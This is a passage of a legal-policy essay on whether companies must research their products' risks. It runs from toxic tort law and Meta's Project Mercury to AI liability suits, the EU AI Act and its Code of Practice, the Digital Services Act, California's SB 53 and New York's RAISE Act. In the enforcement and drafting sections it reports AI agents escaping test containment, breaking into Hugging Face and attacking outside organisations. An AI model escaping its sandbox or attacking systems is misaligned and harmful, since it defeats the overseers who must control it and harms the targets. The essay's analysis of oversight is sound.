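Never testing exposes the public to $100 million in expected losses, but it is the cheapest option for the company unless the chance of outsiders discovering the harm is above 21 per cent. Wagner accepts that her argument may not apply to injuries that appear immediately, or to a rare disease that doctors can trace to a single product, because outsiders usually discover those.

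Juries sometimes punish companies for their ignorance anyway. Wagner reports that two-thirds of the verdicts for women who sued over breast implants included punitive damages. One woman won $840,000 in compensation and $6.5 million in punitive damages from Dow Corning, partly on evidence that it had rushed the product to market without adequate testing. Later studies did not find that implants caused the illnesses that most worried people, so juries may have been punishing companies more for failing to do research than for causing harm. Companies can't plan for this kind of punishment, and they face it only over products that people have already begun to suspect.

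### Making untested products liable

Wagner proposes that courts presume a product caused the claimant's illness if the manufacturer had not done a minimum of testing. The claimant would have to show only that she had been exposed to the product and had a serious illness that it could plausibly cause. The manufacturer could then try to prove the product harmless. In the example above, never testing would cost the manufacturer at least $100 million under this rule, because every victim would benefit from the presumption, as would some people who had fallen ill for other reasons.

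The minimum testing requirement would be low at first, probably one or two short laboratory studies. Companies that met it would face the ordinary rules on causation. Companies that ran a full set of state-of-the-art tests, published the results and found little risk would be immune from suit, even if the product later proved harmful. Wagner would give manufacturers five to ten years' notice before these rules applied.

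Margaret Berger proposed a more drastic change in the same year, 1997. Claimants would no longer have to prove that a substance can cause the illness. They would win by showing exposure, an injury of a kind the substance might cause, and a negligent failure to test or warn, unless the company could prove that something else caused the injury. Berger would also have made managers, directors and shareholders personally liable.

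Richard Pierce's *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts* (1998) agreed that liability rules deter testing and that the damage could be substantial. But Pierce thought both remedies would be worse than the problem. Courts struggle to decide what caused a cancer, and he argued that they would struggle just as much to decide whether a company had tested enough. At the time, a simple test for mutations in bacteria cost under $10,000, the tests required under the Toxic Substances Control Act could cost $300,000 to $700,000, and getting a drug approved by the FDA cost about $231 million on average. Many courts had ruled that even the FDA's tests did not satisfy the duty to test.

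Pierce imagined a man with cancer who had drunk orange juice and coffee every morning for ten years. Both contain natural substances that cause cancer in animals. By a standard measure of potency, each was about twenty times as dangerous as Alar, an apple spray that had caused a public scare. Pierce argued that under the new rules the man could sue the juice and coffee companies, and neither could show that it had tested enough.

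This is a good argument against Berger, who left courts to decide how much investigation is enough. It is much weaker against Wagner, because under Wagner's proposal a coffee company that paid for the cheap laboratory study would again be judged by the ordinary rules, and the man would almost certainly lose. Wagner expected courts to have trouble judging science and wanted a national checklist, ideally from a scientific panel, so that courts would not have to judge it.

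A checklist creates other problems. If the first cheap test comes back positive, Wagner's rule gives the company no legal reason to run a better one, since the claimant still couldn't prove causation. She admits this and prefers a clear rule to a more sophisticated one. Immunity would also leave people without compensation when a fully tested product caused a harm that nobody had thought to test for, as happened with implants and lymphoma. That risk would be greater for AI models, which change faster than any list of tests.

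*Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases* describes a broad consensus among American courts on what a claimant must prove, and defends their traditional approach to causation. An alternative is to treat the failure to test as a public nuisance, which would let a court order the testing before anyone had to prove an injury.

### Meta's Project Mercury

In 2020, researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happened to people who stopped using Facebook. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) quotes company documents reporting that people who stopped for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. Meta did not continue the study.

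Meta's reason for stopping the study is disputed. American school districts suing the company allege that it shut the research down because it had found causal evidence of harm. Meta says the method was flawed because people who think Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better without it, whatever its real effect. Meta's spokesman, quoted by Legal Reader, said the study was a pilot to see whether researchers could get around these expectations, and that they could not. According to Firstpost, one employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another asked whether the company would look like the cigarette makers who hid evidence of harm.

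On either account the question was still open, and a better-designed study could have helped answer it. Like Merck after its first worrying trial of Vioxx, Meta had two explanations that called for different decisions. A duty to investigate would have required Meta to do more research or explain why none was feasible. Under the liability system, the districts' lawyers instead obtained the documents through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. A lawyer advising another company might conclude that Meta should not have started the research.

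Meta has since lost two trials over harm to young users. The New Mexico verdict came on 24 March 2026, and the next day a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge refused a new trial in the Los Angeles case, and Meta appealed in July. In August the New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million (Scripps News, *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health*, 2026). Later that month Meta settled claims by 47 states for up to $17 billion and agreed to stronger protections for children. The settlement cut short a federal trial at which Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

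None of this shows why Meta stopped Project Mercury. A company's product can harm a child whether or not the company hid a study. The states' trial ended without a verdict. School districts' suits were still pending in federal court in July, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

### Suing an AI developer

People have begun to sue AI developers over injuries they blame on chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with a chatbot, took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also died by suicide, allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week to release its GPT-4o model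 before a rival's launch, and that it tested replies to single prompts although the danger lay in long conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

The Raines use the allegedly rushed testing to support claims of defective design and inadequate warnings, much as Borel's lawyers did, rather than suing separately for failure to test. They have evidence that Borel lacked, because transcripts record what the chatbot told their son, so no study is needed to establish what he was exposed to. They must still prove that the conversations contributed to his death.

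Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negligence should be the main basis for such claims. A general-purpose model can injure people in too many ways for narrower rules to cover, and negligence lets a court consider a model's benefits to people other than its developer and users. He also proposes a malfunction rule. If a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the claimant could take her case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. This would help people who have no way to learn which tests a developer skipped.

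Ramakrishnan doesn't think any such reform would be enough. He expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find, which is Wagner's argument applied to AI. He finds this especially disturbing because society depends heavily on developers to discover those risks. He therefore wants the government, or credibly neutral experts, to have the power to make sure developers investigate properly.

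English law may expect even less of the companies that build the models. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement in 2026 on how existing law would apply to harm from AI. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or "insufficiently tested" uses. That makes sense if the customer should have tested the use. But if it also covered tests the developer should have run, a developer could avoid the duty by not running them.

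Businesses that apply the models would bear more of the responsibility. The taskforce expects that a professional could be negligent for using an AI system without checking that it suits the task, or for failing to test its outputs. A company that builds a narrow tool, such as one for reading medical scans, may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool makes errors radiologists would struggle to notice.

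The taskforce also thinks courts could draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records made it harder to work out what had happened. A Missouri appeals court took a similar approach in 1988, when neighbours sued a chemical plant that had failed to record its toxic releases. The neighbours won despite large gaps in their evidence, because the company had caused them. Such an inference reduces the advantage of keeping no records, and a court could apply the same reasoning to a test that the developer should have run.

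Strict liability adds little in Britain for now, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission said in 2025 that it would review how the Act treats software.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. Individuals can claim without proving negligence for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and some losses of property and data.

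A claimant must still prove a defect and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the company refuses an order to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company must then rebut it.

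These presumptions resemble Wagner's, but a missing test does not by itself trigger one. It might if another law made the test a mandatory safety requirement, and courts will have to decide which testing rules count. The directive keeps a state-of-the-art defence, which depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A company therefore cannot rely on its own ignorance, but it may still escape liability for a defect that only new research would have revealed.

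### Where liability runs out

The threat of a lawsuit is most likely to lead a company to do research when an injury appears quickly, victims can trace it to the product, and the company can afford to pay damages. Harm from a chatbot's replies to suicidal users roughly fits that description. A developer that expects families to produce the transcripts in court has a financial reason to test long conversations beforehand.

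The legal duty to investigate doesn't fit slow, widespread harms. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, 5 million of them would have become depressed anyway, and heavy use raises that number by 5 per cent. The chatbot would then cause 250,000 cases of depression, but those would be fewer than one in twenty of the cases among its users, so hardly anyone could prove that it caused theirs. The developer would be best placed to run a study that revealed the pattern, but would have little legal reason to do so.

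The largest harms would cost more than any company could pay. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and its model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. Research that halved the risk would be worth $2.5 billion to society but only $25 million to the developer. If the research cost $200 million, a developer that considered only its liability would not pay for it, even if courts worked perfectly and every victim could prove her case.

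The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that a developer pays for some of the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. This would help if smaller accidents came before a catastrophe. But a court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was, and such estimates can differ by a factor of a thousand. The developer's own research would often be the best evidence, which would give the developer another reason not to do that research.

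## What the law already requires AI developers to investigate

A statute can require research that the threat of lawsuits would never prompt. The European Union's AI Act requires such research for the most capable general-purpose models, and its Digital Services Act requires it for risky new features on the largest online services. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are weaker. They require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and what they found, but largely let each developer decide how much to assess.

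### Article 55 of the AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. No official has to suspect the particular model first, and in this respect the Act works like the EU's chemicals law.

Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The developer must also assess and reduce possible systemic risks, including any that stem from developing the model. Both duties require research, while the rest of the article requires the developer to report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

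The obligations began in August 2025, but Article 55 does not specify which risks a developer should examine or how many tests are enough.

A separate part of the Act will require makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to identify foreseeable risks and test their products. The EU has postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Some organisations will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before deploying a high-risk system (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

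### A voluntary code with legal weight

Most of the detail on Article 55 is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues published in July 2025. Before releasing a model, a developer that signs the code's safety chapter must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process.

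Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must comply with Article 55 whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those that don't sign "need to demonstrate compliance through other means". The Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, will use the Code to assess the developers that rely on it. But under the Code's first objective, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the law. A developer that departs from the Code does not automatically break the law either.

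### Which risks to look for

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, every signatory must investigate whether its model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help them carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people on a large scale, or escape human control. It must investigate all four risks even if nothing suspicious has turned up.

The developer must also list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and then decide which of them are systemic. It must take into account what it knows about its own and similar models, including accidents and near misses, and any warnings from the AI Office or the Office's scientific advisers.

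In the EU, a drug company's risk management plan must include a section on missing information, but this list doesn't have to. The nearest equivalent in the Code requires developers to explain their uncertainties about how people will use the model, which is only part of what they don't know.

For each risk on either list, the developer must gather information from outside its own tests (Measure 3.1). Samwald and colleagues suggest literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, interviews with experts and surveys of people the model may affect. Judge Wisdom required much the same of the asbestos manufacturers when he held that they must keep up with the science. The developer chooses the methods, but the search must be as broad and deep as the risk warrants. For a minor risk, a web search might be enough.

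### Looking for surprises

Measure 3.2 requires signatories to run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of what the model can do and what it tends to do. The evaluations must include open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".

Few laws require a company to look for harms that nobody suspects. EU chemicals law does require testing even when nobody suspects a substance is harmful, but only standard tests for known kinds of harm.

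The open-ended testing, however, is required only as part of analyzing each risk the developer has already identified, and its aim is to improve the developer's understanding of that risk. A team studying cyberattacks may well notice a different risk, which the developer should then add to its list. But a developer that never listed emotional dependence, for example, has no clear duty to study how its model talks to lonely people.

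The Code doesn't specify when a developer can stop this work. It sets no minimum number of hours, testers or prompts, and a minimum might do little good because the testers' skill matters more. But the "state of the art" standard rises when any developer or academic finds a better method. A developer must also record why it chose its methods, and the AI Office can ask to see that record.

### After release

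Measure 3.5 requires developers to keep collecting evidence after the model is on the market. They should look for signs that a risk has become unacceptable and must consider methods such as user feedback, bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws), monitoring public forums, and joint research with academics.

User feedback alone would have the same blind spot as spontaneous drug reports, so the Code also requires the developer to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe. Evaluators must also get the version with the fewest safeguards and any available record of the model's reasoning. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

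If something, such as new evidence, seriously undermines the case for releasing a model, the developer must update the report it gave the AI Office. It must also send an update on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one is about to replace it.

### A margin for what the tests miss

A developer must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept (Measure 4.1). For each systemic risk, it normally defines measurable tiers, including at least one above anything the model has reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. When it compares the model with these tiers, it must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The margin must allow for abilities the tests failed to draw out, improvements after the assessment, safeguards that people get around, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past.

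Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model can complete 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The new model completes 38 per cent. But after the developer's earlier models were released, users found better ways of prompting them, which raised their scores by as much as 15 points. The developer should therefore assume that the new model could reach 53 per cent, and add the safeguards.

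Now suppose the developer spends another month trying to get the model to perform as well as it can. The score rises to 45 per cent, but the developer can show that assessments this thorough have been wrong by no more than 3 points. The upper estimate is now 48 per cent, so the developer can release the model without the extra safeguards. This gives developers a reason to investigate, because those that know less must add a larger margin for error. The old American rule on worst-case analysis created a similar incentive.

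The margin also gives developers a reason to check their old forecasts. Its weakness is that Samwald and colleagues do not set a figure, so each developer chooses its own. A company in a hurry may choose a small margin, though it must explain the choice to the AI Office.

Unlike NEPA, the Code restricts what a signatory may do after a bad result. The signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, though it doesn't need the AI Office to approve that decision. The Office normally receives the report by the day of release, but it can let a developer acting in good faith send the full version up to 15 business days later.

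### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can now demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company can also be fined just for refusing to answer.

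Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), officials can demand a model's weights and source code, and at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal which tests they ran. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market as an interim measure before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

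The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. That is a large workload for a small office. Some months earlier, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández.

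In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. In September a European Commission spokesman said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

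OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the EU AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission's requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission asked whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

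In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to Uuk, who cites the news outlet Rapporteur. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the replies.

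### Does the Act cover testing?

The AI Act may not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests. An unnamed Commission official answered that the AI Office would not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

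Both readings have some support. Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But the exemption is broad, and it is hard to argue that a company has put a model on the market by losing control of it.

Under the official's compromise, a developer that never checked whether its test environment was secure would be held responsible for this under the Act only if a model escaped. That makes responsibility depend partly on luck, whereas Clifford thought his shipowner equally guilty whether or not the ship sank. It would be better to require developers to check whether a test is secure before they run it, because testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous.

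### Assessing a feature before launch

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services every year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must do the assessment even if the feature turns out to be harmless. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

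The Commission's first case enforcing the pre-launch duty was against TikTok. In April 2024 TikTok released TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and users could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed beforehand whether the scheme was addictive, especially for children. It opened a case on 22 April and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. It then promised to withdraw them from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that promise legally binding in August.

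The TikTok case took 105 days, which is remarkably fast for enforcement. It also shows that a regulator can act on a missing assessment without first proving harm. But nobody found out whether the rewards were addictive. Dropping the feature was easier for TikTok than studying it, and the next company with the same idea will have no findings to learn from.

A similar case concerns Grok, an AI chatbot built into the social network X. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced on 26 January that officials would examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's features. They will also examine whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before deploying them, as the law requires for features with a critical impact. This time harm seems to have already occurred. The Commission cited manipulated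 sexually explicit images, some of which may amount to child sexual abuse material. This misuse of an image generator was foreseeable, so the lack of an assessment would be hard to excuse.

The duty will soon apply to ChatGPT, a much more popular chatbot. On 31 August 2026 the Commission said it would classify ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The Digital Services Act gives newly designated services four months to comply. After that, OpenAI will have to assess a major new ChatGPT feature before launching it in the EU, even if the underlying model hasn't changed.

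### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these narrowly, as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

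When the developer releases a new model, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The developer must also send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The internal-use summaries matter because a developer may use a powerful model inside the company for months before selling it, and it is disputed whether the AI Act covers that use.

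SB 53 does not specify what a developer has to test, or how well. Suppose a developer publishes a framework under which it will run one public list of 500 questions about biological weapons and release the model if it answers fewer than half correctly. The developer runs the test, publishes the score and releases the model. If its framework also covers the other listed risks just as briefly, it may well have complied, although the test would provide little evidence of whether the model could help someone build such a weapon. The law does not require developers to look for dangers outside the kinds it lists.

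Supporters of the law can reply that a framework this thin would embarrass its developer, because researchers, journalists, customers and rival companies can read it. Legislators can also use what they learn from it to write better rules. A developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it can't promise careful tests and then skip them. Before SB 53, developers could abandon such promises whenever they liked.

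This is a fair defence of SB 53 as a disclosure law, but it is less persuasive as a defence of SB 53 as a duty to investigate. A developer that promises more research takes on more legal risk than one that promises little, so a cautious company lawyer has a reason to make the framework vague. The penalty is also small, at no more than $1 million per violation. By comparison, the maximum fine under the AI Act for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion.

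New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so developers would have had to investigate that risk to be sure of complying. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely, and the amendments removed the ban. Developers must still report safety incidents sooner in New York, within 72 hours, than in California, where they usually have 15 days. The New York law also creates an office to oversee developers and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

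Federal law could override both states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to replace them. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so developers must comply with SB 53 unless Congress or a court sets it aside. Voters' concerns about AI helped Democrats win both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to surveys that Uuk cites from the Financial Times. Their win probably makes Congress less likely to remove the states' requirements without adding any of its own.

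Federal regulators can use existing powers in the meantime. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. Such a demand can uncover research the companies have already done, but it doesn't require them to do more.

Outside Europe and the United States, South Korea comes closest to the EU's approach. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. China requires a security assessment before companies offer many kinds of chatbot to the public, though much of the assessment concerns prohibited content.

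### What developers have promised to look for

Both the EU's Code and SB 53 rely heavily on the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, December 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52 per cent.

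Nearly all the companies lacked a systematic way to identify unknown risks. They mostly described how they would measure a few dangers they already knew about. Stelling and colleagues graded documents rather than conduct, so a company may do more open-ended testing than it has promised. Several of the frameworks also predate the Code, and companies may have improved them since.

Even so, the documents' omissions matter legally. A Californian developer that never promised to look for unknown risks doesn't break a promise by failing to look. In the EU, that failure could breach the Code, which requires open-ended testing whether or not the developer's framework mentions it. The AI Office would still have to notice the failure and decide how much testing would have been enough.

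The main duties compare as follows.

| Law | Who must investigate | What | When | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Systemic risks, using state-of-the-art evaluations and adversarial testing | Before release and throughout the model's life, though the Act may not cover testing before release | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
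| AI Act, high-risk rules | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Known and foreseeable risks | Before sale and during use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, generally whichever is higher |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Systemic risks of the service | Every year, and before launching a critical feature | 6% of worldwide turnover |
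| SB 53 (California) | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks, as far as the developer's own framework provides | Summary due by release; regular summaries on internal use | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | Much as in California | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

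## Designing a duty to research AI risks

Existing AI laws let developers choose most of what they investigate. Lawmakers who want to require more research must first decide whether developers owe it to anyone, and then write a duty that a company can follow.

### The case for the duty

An AI developer can answer many questions about its model that no one else can, because it has the weights, the training data, the computing power for large experiments and the records of what users typed. An outside scientist can send a chatbot thousands of prompts, but can't see what happened to the people who talked to it every night for three months.

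The developer also profits from releasing the model while other people bear much of the risk, so it has less reason to pay for research that might reveal harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks. They judged users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable, and held the developers of general-purpose models and governing bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks. These are expert opinions and can't prove who is responsible.

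A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has discretion over another person's interests and has undertaken to serve them. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) argues on moral grounds that the developer of an AI assistant can give such an undertaking through the product's design. The assistant seems attentive and concerned, people rely on it for months, and the developer can change its behaviour at any time. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not cancel the undertaking, because fiduciary law typically disregards such disclaimers.

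Fiduciaries owe a duty of care, which includes acquiring the knowledge they need to judge well. Lange concludes that a developer breaches this duty if it could detect a growing pattern of harm but doesn't, even if no one could have prevented the harm or the developer's decisions turned out well. Clifford similarly held that the shipowner was guilty even if his ship came home safely.

Lange's argument does not cover strangers, such as someone killed by a weapon that a chatbot helped to design, because a fiduciary owes duties to the particular people who rely on her. Lange also leaves aside models that people download and run themselves. Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries, partly because the label might displace stronger regulation. Lange replies by limiting the idea to assistants that people use over long periods, and by offering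 it alongside regulation. A simpler principle is enough to cover strangers. People who throw fireworks into a subway entrance have to check first that nobody is down there, even though they never undertook to look after the passengers.

### Objections and replies

A model that can discuss anything can hurt people in countless ways, so opponents say a duty to research its risks has no natural limit. Supporters can answer that the law should list the questions a developer must study and let it stop when further results would no longer change a decision. But developers and regulators will disagree about which results matter and which studies are feasible. When a developer claims it can't afford some form of monitoring, Lange would have independent reviewers examine its data and cost estimates and publish their conclusions. Reviewers should also have to propose extra questions before the study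 starts, unless new evidence turns up later. This would guard against a problem seen in American environmental law, where judges could always find one more thing an agency should have studied.

Research also costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, deals with this by sorting developers into tiers. Its main duties apply to companies that have had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. The heaviest duties start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

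Exempting small companies creates a gap, though. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He was right to worry about weapons, because one person misusing one model could cause serious harm. Exempting small companies is more reasonable for harms to a product's own users, since fewer people can get hurt.

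A third complaint is that careful companies will lose to careless ones. If one developer waits six months and its rival releases an equally dangerous model, the public faces the danger anyway. This is a reason to make every company selling in the country wait by law, rather than rely on one company's conscience. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated the race between developers and between states among the most severe of the 24 risks. A national law can't slow a foreign company that sells only elsewhere, so the length of the delay matters. Three weeks of tests is a small handicap, and developers can do much of the work while still training the model.

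Finally, safety research is a public good. If one company learned how chatbots affect people with psychosis, its competitors and health services would benefit, but it alone would have paid. Opponents conclude that governments should do such research, as they do other basic science. That is reasonable for general questions, but governments can't study a particular model without its weights and records, and the next version may behave differently. A sensible rule would require developers to answer specific questions about their own products and to give public researchers what they need to answer general ones.

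### Who must investigate, and which harms

Most drafters use computing power to decide who is covered. California's threshold is ten times the EU's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the think tank CSIS, cites a May 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that only three models were above California's threshold and about fifteen were between the two. Outsiders can only estimate these numbers, so the law should make developers report them.

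Someone must also be able to change the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise it but not lower it, which makes sense only if small models stay safe. In the EU, the AI Office can directly designate a model below the threshold, which is the better rule if developers keep getting more capability from less computing power.

Alternatively, a law can define the models it covers by what they can do. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from Mark Warner, covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety. This definition describes the concern accurately, but a developer has to test its model to find out whether the law applies. A drafter could require a short screening test for every model above a low computing threshold and reserve the full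 duty for models that do well on it.

The list of harms can be too narrow or too broad. The FRONTIER Act covers much the same single-incident catastrophes as California's law, so it would not cover a chatbot that made 2,000 people psychotic one at a time. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, another Senate bill, is too broad. It defines loss of control to include any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that wrote 300 words when asked for 200 would count.

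A better rule would set a short list of extreme dangers that every covered developer must examine, and add a general duty to follow up evidence of other serious harm.

### What triggers the duty, and whether internal use counts

The size or ability of a model should be enough to trigger the duty to research extreme dangers, because waiting for evidence could mean waiting until many people have been killed. For other harms, the trigger can combine credible reports, which work like a signal in drug safety, with a plausible explanation of how the model might be responsible. The stronger one is, the less the law should require of the other, as in American chemical testing.

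The duty should begin when the company receives the evidence, even if no official has issued an order. The EPA has made slow progress with chemicals because it has to build each case itself. The company should also keep a short record of every suspicion it decides not to pursue, with its reasons.

Many proposals apply only when a developer releases a model, but a model can do damage before then. The break-in at Hugging Face began during a safety exercise, when over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment to look for answers to their task, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI had not released anything. Developers also use unreleased models to build the next ones. The independent evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the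 research.

The bills differ on internal use. The Risk Evaluation Act defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so its ban on deploying untested models would not stop a developer from using one internally. The FRONTIER Act would require a summary of the risks of internal use, normally every three months. A drafter could treat internal use as acting once a model can reach outside systems or can do AI research with little supervision. Testing a model in a sealed environment would not count as acting, provided the developer had first checked that the environment was sealed.

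### Questions, deadlines and restrictions

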